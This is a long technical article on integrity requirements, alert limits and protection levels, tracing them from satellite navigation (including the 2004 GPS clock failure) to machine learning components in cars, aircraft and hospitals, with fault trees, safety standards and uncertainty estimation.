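# Integrity and timely warnings for machine learning in safety-critical systems

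## What integrity means and where the idea comes from

In satellite navigation, integrity is the trust that users can place in a system's output. It includes the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use that output. Integrity matters most where people cannot check the output themselves. A pilot descending through cloud, for example, cannot see the ground to check the position on the display. A receiver that is right nearly all the time can still cause a crash if it is wrong for a few seconds and gives no warning.

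Machine learning raises the same problem in aircraft, cars, hospital equipment and industrial plant. Engineers now equip these with software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it can pass nearly every test and then fail in use without warning. Satellite navigation is a good place to start because its engineers have had to specify what counts as a dangerous unwarned error, how often one may happen and how quickly a warning must follow.

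### Integrity, accuracy, availability and continuity

Accuracy describes how close the output usually comes to the truth. In aviation, the common measure is the error that 95 per cent of outputs stay within. Availability is the share of time the system is usable and meets its integrity requirement. Continuity is the probability that a system usable at the start of an operation stays usable until the end.

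A system can have some of these properties without the others. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose errors grow while its own estimate of uncertainty grows with them, so that it withdraws the position and warns the user before the deadline. This system has poor accuracy, but its integrity is intact. A small average error does not establish integrity, because the average contains almost no information about the rare large error that occurs without warning. Availability and continuity requirements limit how often a system can withhold its position. Without them, a receiver that never allowed anyone to use it would satisfy the integrity requirement despite being worthless, so aviation sets figures for all four properties together.

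A few companion terms make the definition precise. The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate without a warning. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and an effective warning. Hazardous misleading information is an output that the system declares usable although its error exceeds the alert limit and no warning has come in time. Integrity risk is the probability of hazardous misleading information during a stated operation or period. Yan and colleagues write the requirement as

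Pr(H) ≤ IR,

where H is the event that hazardous misleading information occurs during the operation and IR is the risk allowed for that same operation.

Nobody in the aircraft can observe H directly, because the receiver's true error is unknown. If the error were known, the receiver could subtract it. The receiver instead computes a bound called the protection level, chosen so that the probability of the true error exceeding it undetected should be no greater than the allowed integrity risk. It then compares the protection level with the alert limit and, if the protection level is larger, declares the service unavailable for that operation.

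### Four cases

Comparing the true error, the protection level and the alert limit gives four cases. The cases below use invented figures for an operation with a vertical alert limit of 50 m.

| Case | True error | Protection level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 5 m | 20 m | The pilot uses the position, and it is safe to use |
| Justified unavailability | 5 m | 60 m | The receiver withdraws the position because it cannot vouch for it |
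| Misleading information | 30 m | 20 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| Hazardous misleading information | 55 m | 20 m | The pilot relies on a dangerous position, and no warning comes in time |

In the second case the position was good, but the pilot could not use it. This is not a malfunction, because the error could have been 55 m with the same protection level, and the receiver cannot tell the two situations apart. The third case causes no harm this time, but it shows that something in the calculation of the bound has failed, and only luck kept the error under 50 m. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) classes any error that reaches or exceeds the protection level without a warning as an integrity event, whether or not the error exceeds the alert limit.

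The cockpit display shows a position and a protection level of 20 m in normal use and in both kinds of misleading information, so the pilot cannot tell the three cases apart. The pilot therefore relies on work done beforehand to justify the bound.

### The figures for one approach

An approach with vertical guidance is a descent towards a runway in which the navigation system guides the aircraft in height as well as from side to side. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, sets separate requirements for each type of operation. The European Union lists them for EGNOS, its system for correcting and monitoring signals from the American Global Positioning System (GPS). For the class of approach called APV-I they are:

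| Requirement | APV-I approach |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m |
| Time to alert | 10 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Accuracy, 95 per cent of the time | 16 m horizontal, 20 m vertical |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99 to 99.999 per cent |

An integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ means one approach in five million, whereas the accuracy row sets no limit on the error in one output in twenty.

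The figures depend on the operation as much as on the equipment. An aircraft crossing an ocean may use the same satellites with an alert limit of 7.4 km and a time to alert of five minutes. A claim that a receiver "has integrity" therefore means little without a stated operation.

The European Union's commitments for EGNOS relax ICAO's continuity requirement but not its integrity requirement. The EU commits to the full integrity figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a warning in under six seconds, and vertical accuracy of 4 m, which is five times better than ICAO requires. In the core of the service area, however, it commits only to a continuity risk below 1 × 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds, about twelve times the ICAO figure. ICAO's guidance lets authorities publish procedures anyway if they add measures to cope with interruptions, such as forbidding flight plans that rely on satellite navigation alone.

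The integrity figure cannot be derived from the accuracy figure alone. If vertical errors followed a normal distribution exactly, 4 m at 95 per cent would imply a standard deviation of about 2 m, and an error beyond 11 m would have a probability of about one in ten million. Everyday measurements cannot establish that the distribution holds for errors that rare. Large errors mostly come from faults, which are conditions that produce errors outside the model of normal errors, so a distribution fitted to ordinary days does not describe them.

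### Checking the satellites

A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites at known positions and converts each delay into a distance. It needs four distances to solve for latitude, longitude, height and the error of its own clock. With a fifth, it can test whether all five are consistent with a single position. They are generally inconsistent when one satellite's clock has drifted. With a sixth, the receiver can also identify the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether the remaining five distances are consistent.

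Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. It needs no outside help, but it needs extra satellites in favourable parts of the sky, and most versions assume that no more than one satellite fails at a time. An advanced version, ARAIM, is intended for more demanding landing approaches. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* requires a warning to the pilot within six seconds, with a vertical limit of 35 m for one such approach.

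Ground monitoring performs the check outside the aircraft. EGNOS has a network of stations at precisely surveyed positions, so it can compare the distance to each satellite implied by its signal with the expected distance. A processing centre uses the differences to compute corrections and bounds on the errors that remain after correction. These errors come from the satellites' orbits and clocks and from the delay caused by the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. Geostationary satellites relay the corrections and bounds to aircraft, along with an alert if a navigation satellite is faulty. The aircraft's receiver calculates its protection levels from the bounds and the geometry of the satellites in view.

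The time to alert has to cover that whole chain, up to when the equipment in the aircraft announces the warning. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, the stations make observations once a second, so even a perfect detector may have to wait for the next observation to detect a fault.

A ground station hundreds of kilometres away cannot detect errors that arise near the user, such as the delay when a signal bounces off a building before reaching the receiver. The European Union's integrity calculation assumes an aircraft in flight under an open sky, and its documentation excludes ships, which move among port buildings, bridges and other vessels. A ship's receiver could run the same formula on the same broadcast data, but the resulting protection level would not be guaranteed. Engineers of automated road vehicles call the stated conditions in which a system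 is meant to work its operational design domain.

### The clock failure of 1 January 2004

Satellite navigation depends on accurate clocks because light covers about 300 m in a millionth of a second. On 1 January 2004, the atomic clock on GPS satellite 23 failed. The main record of the failure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks GPS performance every quarter.

The FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Performance Analysis Report* (2004) puts the start of the failure at about 18:30 Greenwich time. The error in the distance to the satellite grew from 1 m to 500 m in 150 seconds and passed 5,000 m within 700 seconds. Two hours later, the satellite's broadcast still marked it as healthy. The log of outages starts at 21:18, 2 hours and 48 minutes after the onset, which confirms the familiar account of a warning that came hours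 late. Inside GNSS's *Modernization Milestone* also puts the delay at almost three hours and the error by then at 280,000 m, which a clock error of less than a thousandth of a second was enough to produce.

The effect on users depended on where they were and how their receivers responded. The FAA calculated positions at its reference stations without excluding faulty satellites. The largest horizontal error that day was 7.8 km at Juneau, Alaska, 10.8 km at Cold Bay and 122 m at Boston. Yet Juneau's results looked excellent by the ordinary measures of accuracy and availability, with 95 per cent of horizontal errors over the 24 hours within 3.7 m and availability of 100 per cent.

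The position error at Juneau returned to normal whenever the receiver dropped satellite 23 because of a lost signal or poor measurements. A receiver with fault exclusion drops a faulty satellite deliberately. Users without that protection depended on a flag that stayed wrong for about a thousand times the ten seconds allowed for a warning on an APV-I approach. There had never been a guarantee that GPS alone would warn users that quickly, so ground monitoring and receiver checks are used to provide timely warnings.

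The harm extended beyond navigation, because telephone networks also take their timing from GPS. Curry (2016), in *SVN 23*, lists a major GPS failure on the same date in the network of the British telephone company BT. He does not describe the damage.

The summary of the FAA's report gives 24.9 m as the largest range error of the quarter and lists every satellite as within specification. Those figures came from a single site, Atlantic City in New Jersey, and do not include the failure. The GPS operators' own monitoring also had gaps, because satellites could move out of range of their stations. Another satellite had broadcast an error of 200 km in July 2001. According to Inside GNSS, the operators made two changes after these failures. They now remove a suspect satellite from service before they look for the cause, and in September 2005 they began to take in data from a second network of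 stations, so that several stations watch each satellite continuously.

### Two other meanings of the word

In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data without permission, whether in storage or in transit. A checksum or a digital signature can establish that data are unaltered, but not that they are true. The false time signal of 2004 could have carried a valid signature, and the receivers in Alaska would still have had the same errors.

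In industrial safety, integrity is a grade of dependability. Engineers give a protective function, such as an automatic shutdown valve, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 based on how rarely it may fail to act when needed. This is closer to the navigation sense because both concern the probability of a dangerous failure. However, a safety integrity level applies to a function as designed and maintained, while a protection level changes from second to second with conditions.

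### Trained models and their confidence

A trained model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and in a large model nobody can easily read it from the parameters. An engineer can explain why a clock error of one microsecond becomes a range error of 300 m, but can seldom explain in the same way why a model mistook a patch of shadow for a runway marking.

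A model can be wrong and still report high confidence, and the usual arithmetic shows how. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, computes a score z for each category and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a camera system at an airport has only two categories, "vehicle" and "aircraft", and a deer walks onto the runway. The model has to divide all of the probability between the two. If it scores "vehicle" 8 and "aircraft" 2, it outputs "vehicle" with a probability of 99.8 per cent. The formula that converts scores to probabilities only compares the scores with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the input resembles anything in the training examples. This is the fourth case in the table above, a wrong answer with a high probability.

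Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies observed. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 in every 100 outputs given a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be right. Calibration is useful and measurable, but it has limits. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration also describes groups of cases, so it gives no assurance about any single case. Nor does a test that confirms a model's calibration at 90 per cent show how well calibrated it is at one in five million. Yan and colleagues make the same point about navigation, where an uncertainty interval with well-supported coverage is not automatically a protection bound for a particular integrity requirement.

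Calibration also holds only for data similar to the data used to measure it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, a road authority repaints its signs, or a fleet of cars developed with summer pictures is driven in winter. The ship in port has much the same problem when it applies a formula meant for aircraft, but an engineer can predict that buildings will reflect radio signals, whereas a trained model may be disrupted by a change that no person would notice.

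### What made integrity workable for satellites

Before trained models became the main concern, some engineers had tried to extend integrity from radio signals to cameras. In *Innovation* (2015), Calhoun, Raquet and Peterson designed a monitor for an aircraft refuelling behind a tanker. It compares the camera's picture with 504 computer-generated views of the tanker from inside the permitted zone, and raises an alarm if the match is poor. A missed detection is a fault that the monitor does not report, and a false alarm is a warning given when the output was fit for use. In simulation, missed detections came to about one in a thousand, with false alarms below 5 per cent. The test was easy because the simulated camera pictures and the reference views came from the same model of the tanker.

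A missed detection does harm only when there is a fault to miss, so the probability of a fault is multiplied by the probability of missing it. A monitor that missed one fault in a thousand could therefore meet the APV-I figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ if dangerous faults arose in no more than one approach in 5,000. Showing that it does requires knowing how often those faults arise. According to Yan and colleagues, every integrity argument rests on assumptions about how normal errors behave, how errors from different sources depend on one another, which faults can occur, and how often they do.

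Satellite navigation could supply these partly because its error has an agreed measure, the metre, and because analysts can later reconstruct where a satellite was to within centimetres. Anyone applying integrity to a trained model needs the same advantages or substitutes for them. A model that estimates distance also has an error in metres, but for one that reads scans or describes a scene, someone must first decide which mistakes count and how large a mistake is too large.

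A satellite constellation provides redundancy with almost no extra effort, since there are usually more satellites overhead than the receiver needs, each with its own clock. Two models trained on the same examples may provide much less redundancy, because both can give the same wrong answer.

Heng, Gao and colleagues, in *Innovation*, screened 397 million navigation messages that about 410 ground stations collected between June 2000 and August 2010. They looked for occasions when a satellite marked healthy had an error beyond its tolerance, and found 1,256 candidates by the 2008 standard, most of them early in the period. No two occurred at once from 4 January 2004 onwards, which supports the assumption on which most receiver checks depend. The failure of 1 January 2004 is missing from their results because the reference data for that satellite's clock were absent on that day. A trained model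 enters service with no comparable history, and each retraining produces a different function that has no failure record yet.

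## Writing an integrity requirement for a machine learning system

An integrity requirement limits how often a dangerous error may occur without a timely warning during a stated operation. ICAO has set the figures for aircraft approaches. Makers of lane-keeping systems or software that reads scans usually have no published figures to use, so they have to derive each one from the harm an error could cause.

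Engineers write an integrity requirement in a fixed order. They name the operation and the harm, then find out which output errors could lead to that harm. Next they set the alert limit, the time to alert, the integrity risk and the continuity requirement. Finally, they divide the permitted risk among its possible causes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a similar sequence for safety work in general, with hazard analysis and risk assessment before any written requirement.

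### From the harm to the output error

The description of an operation needs to be more specific than "driving" or "diagnosis" and cover the places and conditions, the length of exposure, and what people or machines do with the output. One hospital might use a scan-reading model to sort a radiologist's worklist, while another uses the same model to decide who goes home. If the model misses a tumour, the first hospital reports it late and the second may never treat it.

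A hazard is a condition in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Engineers can search for hazards forwards, by asking how each output of each model could be wrong and tracing the consequences, or backwards, by starting from an accident and looking for everything that could cause it. The backward search also finds causes outside the model, such as worn brakes, but neither search guarantees a complete list.

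The forward search is harder for a trained model than for a valve. An engineer who knows a valve's design can list how it fails (it sticks open, sticks shut or leaks) and what causes each failure. For a model, the engineer can list the wrong outputs but usually not the inputs that produce them.

One partial remedy is to tie the hazard analysis to the data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI in safety functions, and its text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It lists four checks on the data:

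- every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has corresponding data;
- the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario;
- there are enough data, and they are diverse enough;
- the model's results stay stable under variations that a person would consider unimportant.

These checks can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of.

### Keeping a car in its lane

In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and other engineers at Ford worked through most of this procedure for a car's estimate of its own position. The harm they considered was a fatal crash after the car left its lane.

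The alert limit depends on the dimensions of the road and the car. An American freeway lane is 3.6 m wide, and the largest ordinary passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long, which leaves 0.75 m on each side on a straight road. In a bend, the corners of the car come closer to the lines. For a radius of 150 m and a permitted error of 1.5 m along the road, the margin shrinks to 0.72 m. An error in heading also swings the ends of the car sideways, so Reid and colleagues set aside 0.15 m for a heading error of 1.5 degrees, leaving a lateral alert limit of 0.57 m. On local streets, with narrower lanes and tighter bends, the limit is 0.29 m both sideways and along the road.

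Reid and colleagues also derived an accuracy requirement from the alert limit by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. If errors exceed the limit with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the limit lies at 5.73 standard deviations, and 95 per cent of errors stay within about a third of it, or 0.20 m on freeways and 0.10 m on local streets. Real errors may not follow that distribution, as they note, so the accuracy figures can only be used to rule out sensors that are clearly too inaccurate.

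The derivation includes an update rate of 100 to 200 positions a second but no time to alert. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines a related quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from the start of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and react to it within that time.

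Suppose a fault makes the position error grow by 0.5 m per second on a straight freeway, and the car's steering follows the wrong position exactly. The wheels reach the line after 1.5 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval. The error passes the alert limit of 0.57 m after 1.14 seconds, leaving 0.36 seconds for the warning and the response. A designer might allow 0.2 seconds for the warning and the remaining 0.16 seconds for the fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the model's output may not be used. No human driver could respond in that time. Lowering the alert limit to 0.3 m would leave 0.9 seconds, but the system would withdraw more often.

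The integrity risk starts from a target for the whole vehicle. Commercial aviation in the United States averaged 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per vehicle mile between 2010 and 2015, against 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ on the roads in 2016. Reid and colleagues took the aviation figure as their goal. They describe it as a hundredfold improvement, although the ratio is nearer 47. Allowing for crashes that kill more than one person, and rounding down, gave a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They then assumed that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash and wrote

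target = (fatal crashes per failure) × (vehicle failures + driving-system failures)

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻² × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) per mile.

Half of the permitted failures are allocated to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the sensors and software that replace the driver. Within the driving system, localisation is allowed 10⁻⁹ failures per mile because planning and control both depend on it. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles an hour, that is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and Reid and colleagues adopted the stricter limit of 10⁻⁸.

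The permitted failure rate depends on the assumption that one failure in 100 causes a fatal crash. This is cautious compared with the record of human drivers in America, where one in 172 police-recorded crashes is fatal and many minor crashes go unrecorded. But human drivers often brake or swerve at the last moment, and a car that trusts a wrong position may crash more severely. If one failure in ten were fatal, the permitted failure rate would fall tenfold.

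Continuity matters because a withdrawal can itself be dangerous. For example, a car's fallback might be to stop in a live lane, and one such stop in 10,000 might cause a serious crash. If the designers accept 10⁻⁸ serious crashes an hour from this cause, the system may withdraw unexpectedly no more than once in 10,000 hours.

Reid and colleagues' results, combined with these invented figures for timing and continuity, give the following requirement. On mapped American freeways at up to 137 km/h, the probability that the lateral error exceeds 0.57 m and no warning reaches the fallback within 0.2 seconds shall be at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. The system shall withdraw unexpectedly no more than once in 10,000 hours. The requirement doesn't mention machine learning. It also doesn't cover other road users, and a car that measures its position in the lane to the centimetre can still hit a pedestrian.

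### Dividing the risk among causes

A fault tree is a diagram with the harmful event at the top and its causes branching out below. Engineers add the probabilities of several rare causes if any one of them is enough, and multiply the probabilities of two independent causes if both must occur together.

The most important branch for a trained model usually combines a dangerous error with a failure to detect it. A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether the model's output may be used while the system is running. As in navigation, the rate of unwarned errors is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the monitor misses. If the budget is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor may miss at most one in 10,000 of those errors, and missing that many would leave none of the budget for hardware faults.

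Suppose that low sun causes one in 100 of the model's dangerous errors and blinds the monitor at the same time. Low sun alone would then cause 10⁻⁶ unwarned errors per hour, a hundred times the budget, however well the monitor performs in other conditions. The tree therefore needs the monitor's miss rate when the model is wrong, rather than its average miss rate. This is much harder to measure because the model is rarely wrong.

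Fault trees also assume that engineers can treat each cause separately. In ordinary safety software, a programmer can add a safeguard against one hazard and test it without disturbing the others. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this isn't possible with trained models. Extra training pictures of cyclists at dusk may improve the branch for that hazard but also change how the model responds to pedestrians in rain. After each retraining, engineers have to re-estimate every branch that contains the model.

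### When the output is not a measurement

A position error has a natural unit. Other outputs need something else in place of the alert limit.

| Output | What takes the place of the alert limit | Example of a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | A limit in the same unit, often different in each direction | The model puts the car ahead 5 m too far away |
| Class label | A list of confusions that the operation cannot tolerate | The model reads a stop sign as a speed limit |
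| Detected object | A distance or time by which a relevant object must appear on the list | A pedestrian 23 m ahead is absent from the list |
| Risk score | A missed case at the decision threshold, with a limit on calibration error for each group | A patient about to collapse scores too low to trigger a call |
| Free text | Limits on the items that can be checked and on the actions that the text can trigger | A discharge letter contains ten times the right dose |

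A measured quantity may need one limit for overestimates and another for underestimates. Overestimating the gap to the car ahead can cause a collision, whereas underestimating it by the same amount causes needless braking.

A class label is either right or wrong, so the requirement has to distinguish between kinds of mistake. Reading a 50 km/h sign as 40 is a nuisance, but reading a stop sign as a speed limit may kill someone. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, because a model could label 99 per cent of signs correctly and still make most of its mistakes on stop signs.

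An object detector can miss an object, put it in the wrong place or report one that does not exist. Whether a miss matters depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, with half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 m to stop, so the detector has to report a pedestrian in the car's path before the car gets that close. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance is about 10 m. False detections need a separate requirement, because sudden braking for an object that does not exist can cause a rear-end collision.

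A risk score is harder to judge because a single case cannot prove it wrong. If a hospital's model gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of collapse and the patient collapses, the score may still have been right. Designers can instead apply the requirement to the decision based on the score. If nurses call a doctor when the score passes 20 per cent, the dangerous error is a lower score for a patient who needed the doctor. Designers can count these errors, but changing the threshold changes the count even if the model stays the same. They can also set calibration limits for each group of patients, such as children or people with kidney disease, to check whether the scores themselves are misleading.

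For most purposes, there is no defensible way to measure error in free text. Two summaries of a patient's history can share almost no words and both be right, or differ only by a missing "not" that makes one of them wrong. Some content, such as the dose, the name of the drug and the side of the body for an operation, can be extracted and compared with ordinary limits. For the rest, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends showing the exact source passages behind each claim, separating evidence from inference, and giving no answer when the sources are weak or contradictory. It also warns that a reference can lend authority to a conclusion that the passage does not support, so references still need to be checked.

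They also recommend taking authority over actions away from the model. It may propose an action, but a separate mechanism decides whether it goes ahead, and high-risk actions need independent verification. An infusion pump with a fixed maximum dose works on this principle, because the limit applies regardless of the text that led to the order. These recommendations rest on a design argument with no new measurements, so they provide no failure rate for a fault tree.

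Errors are also hard to define for outputs that look simpler than text. According to the National Academies, it is unclear how to formally specify that a picture contains a car. In practice, people label examples, and those examples serve as the specification. The examples cannot cover every possible input, and some labels are wrong.

Designers then often fall back on requirements for performance and robustness. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, report that this is always the form of the safety requirements in AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Performance covers measures such as the share of pedestrians that the model detects. Robustness means that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged:

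if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′),

where f is the model, d measures the difference between two inputs and ε is the largest difference under consideration. Someone has to choose d, and a measure that suits camera noise may be useless for fog. A robust output can also be wrong. A model that calls every sign a speed limit satisfies the condition perfectly.

### Images, hours and operations

The ICAO figure for an APV-I approach is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, while a camera model produces an output for every image. An approach lasting 150 seconds, at 30 images a second, contains 4,500 images. If errors in different images were independent, the risk R for the approach would be related to the risk p for one image by

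R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np,

with n = 4,500. The permitted risk per image would then be about 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or 4.4 in 100 billion.

However, successive images are almost identical, so their errors are rarely independent. If glare on the lens makes the model wrong for the whole approach, that counts as one episode instead of 4,500 separate chances of failure, and the permitted risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. If errors last five seconds, the approach contains 30 such periods, and the permitted risk is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ for each.

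An error rate measured on single images does not determine the risk of the whole operation. Suppose two models are each wrong on 2 in 10 million images, but the first makes isolated errors and the second is wrong for whole approaches at a time. With the first model, an approach of 4,500 images has a probability of about 9 in 10,000 of containing at least one wrong image, which is 4,500 times the probability with the second.

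The model whose errors last longer may still be more dangerous. The time to alert for this approach is ten seconds, or 300 images. An isolated error disappears long before then, so it does not count as hazardous misleading information, but an error that persists without a warning does. Yan and colleagues point out that the risk at a single moment and the risk over an operation need matching definitions of the event and an allowance for dependence over time. For a continuous output, the clearest solution is to define the event as an episode in which the error stays beyond the alert limit for longer than the time to alert, and to limit the number of episodes per operation. A device that acts irreversibly on a single output needs a limit for each output instead.

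Converting to hours makes different forms of transport easier to compare. The first four rows below come from the requirements that Reid and colleagues collected, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Operation | Alert limit | Stated risk | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship near the coast | 25 m horizontal | 10⁻⁵ in 3 hours | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Aircraft descending to 200 feet | 35 m vertical | 10⁻⁷ in 150 seconds | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
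| Aircraft landing on instruments | 5 m vertical | 10⁻⁹ in 150 seconds | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Train on one of several parallel tracks | 2.5 m horizontal | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| Car on a freeway | 0.57 m lateral | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁸ |

By this measure, the requirement for the descent to 200 feet is 240 times looser than the car's. But an aircraft spends only 150 seconds of each flight on the approach, and at 200 feet the pilot can still abandon the landing, whereas a car's localisation system has to work for the whole journey. The car also has by far the smallest alert limit in the table, so it needs both a strict probability and a small error.

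### Safety integrity levels

The four safety integrity levels used in industry, or SILs, come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 26262 has its own automotive levels, ASIL A to D. Engineers choose an ASIL from the severity of the possible injury, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Reid and colleagues give this approximate comparison:

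| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | ASIL A |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | ASIL B or C |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | ASIL D |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | No equivalent |

These rates apply to functions in frequent or continuous use. A shutdown valve is rarely used, so its limit is set per demand. At SIL 3, it must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands.

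Reid and colleagues observe that their 10⁻⁸ per hour matches the ASIL D figure of ten failures in a billion hours. But in ISO 26262 that figure is a target for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, so the match is less helpful for software than it looks. Design mistakes cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The standards deal with these mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test the software.

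A trained model's mistakes are mostly systematic, in that a model that misreads an image will misread an identical one tomorrow. Its failure rate depends on how often it encounters such images, and therefore on its surroundings as well as the model itself. A car that moves from Arizona to Norway may have a different failure rate even if its software does not change.

### What the standards contain on learned components

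TR 5469 acknowledges that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It classifies AI by usage level, which describes the model's role, and by technology class, which describes how far engineers can show that the model is safe. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D, separation prevents any effect. Class I covers AI that existing standards can handle, and Class II covers AI that needs additional methods. Class III AI is allowed only at level D because no known methods reduce its risk sufficiently. Level D is also the only level at which the model may continue learning in use.

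For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts two earlier standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for systems that cause harm while working as built, such as a camera that cannot see well enough in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, including how to define its inputs, limit its output errors and choose thresholds. It leaves the hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. Because applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly, it sets no detailed requirements that apply to every product, such as an acceptable error rate for pedestrian detectors. Each project needs its own argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough.

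ISO's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists TR 5469 as the most recent edition, and it still appears to be current in late 2026. It contains guidance but no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards (DIN's project record, *Artificial intelligence*), Part 2 will give guidance (BSI's notice, *New Work Item Proposal*), and Part 3 will give examples. Part 3 is well short of publication, since its latest recorded stage is the end of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

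### Whether a model can have an integrity level

Some engineers object that giving a SIL or ASIL to a trained model is meaningless. They argue that hardware failure rates do not describe the model's mistakes, and that the process rules for software depend on a written specification that reviewers can trace into the code. The Bureau of Indian Standards text supports much of this objection. In training, a collection of data replaces the specification, and tests based on program structure lose much of their value. A "SIL 3" certificate for a model's parameter file would also leave out the operation, the surroundings and the harm.

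The integrity level belongs to the safety function. IEC 61508 defines a safety function by the hazardous event it guards against, so the function "stop the car before it hits a pedestrian" includes the camera, the model, the monitor, the computer and the brakes. *Safety* makes a related point with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst less likely, but if the tank does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the tank safer even with thinner walls.

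This reply is correct about the definition, but it does not remove the difficulty in every design. The valve works because it responds to pressure without relying on the walls. Similarly, a pedestrian-detection function can reach a high integrity level with an unreliable model if radar or another independent system can also detect pedestrians and stop the car. If only the camera model can detect pedestrians, nothing else can make up for its misses, so the model itself must meet the function's requirement.

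## Putting a trustworthy bound on a model's error

A satellite receiver computes a protection level along with every position. Most trained models produce only an answer, so their designers have to add a bound on the error. They can train the model to predict how large its errors will be, measure its errors on examples held out of training, or combine the two.

### Predicting the spread of the error

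Take a camera model that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Its designers can give the network two outputs for each image, a mean μ, which is the estimate, and a variance σ², whose square root σ is the expected spread of the error. They treat the true distance y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and train the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood. Apart from a constant, its value for one example is

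L = ½ [ln σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²].

The second term is large when the error is large compared with σ. The first term grows with σ, so the network cannot avoid the penalty by predicting a very large σ everywhere. For an error of 2 m, the loss is 2.0 when σ is 1 m, 1.2 when σ is 2 m and 2.3 when σ is 10 m. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error.

This causes trouble when a large network memorises its training examples. Its errors on those examples shrink almost to zero, and the spread that minimises the loss shrinks with them. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing training methods gave good uncertainty estimates only after recalibration on examples held back from training. Without that step, the predicted spreads were close to zero and gave users almost no information about errors on new data.

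Their own method trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes the network, and then fits a small spread predictor on the held-back examples. The spread predictor also uses the network's middle layers, because the last layers may have discarded information that does not affect the mean. Fog, for example, might leave the estimated distance unchanged but make it less reliable.

An ensemble is a group of models that make the same prediction. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended training five networks on the same data from different random starting points. With M networks, the combined mean μ* is the average of their means, and the combined variance is

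σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

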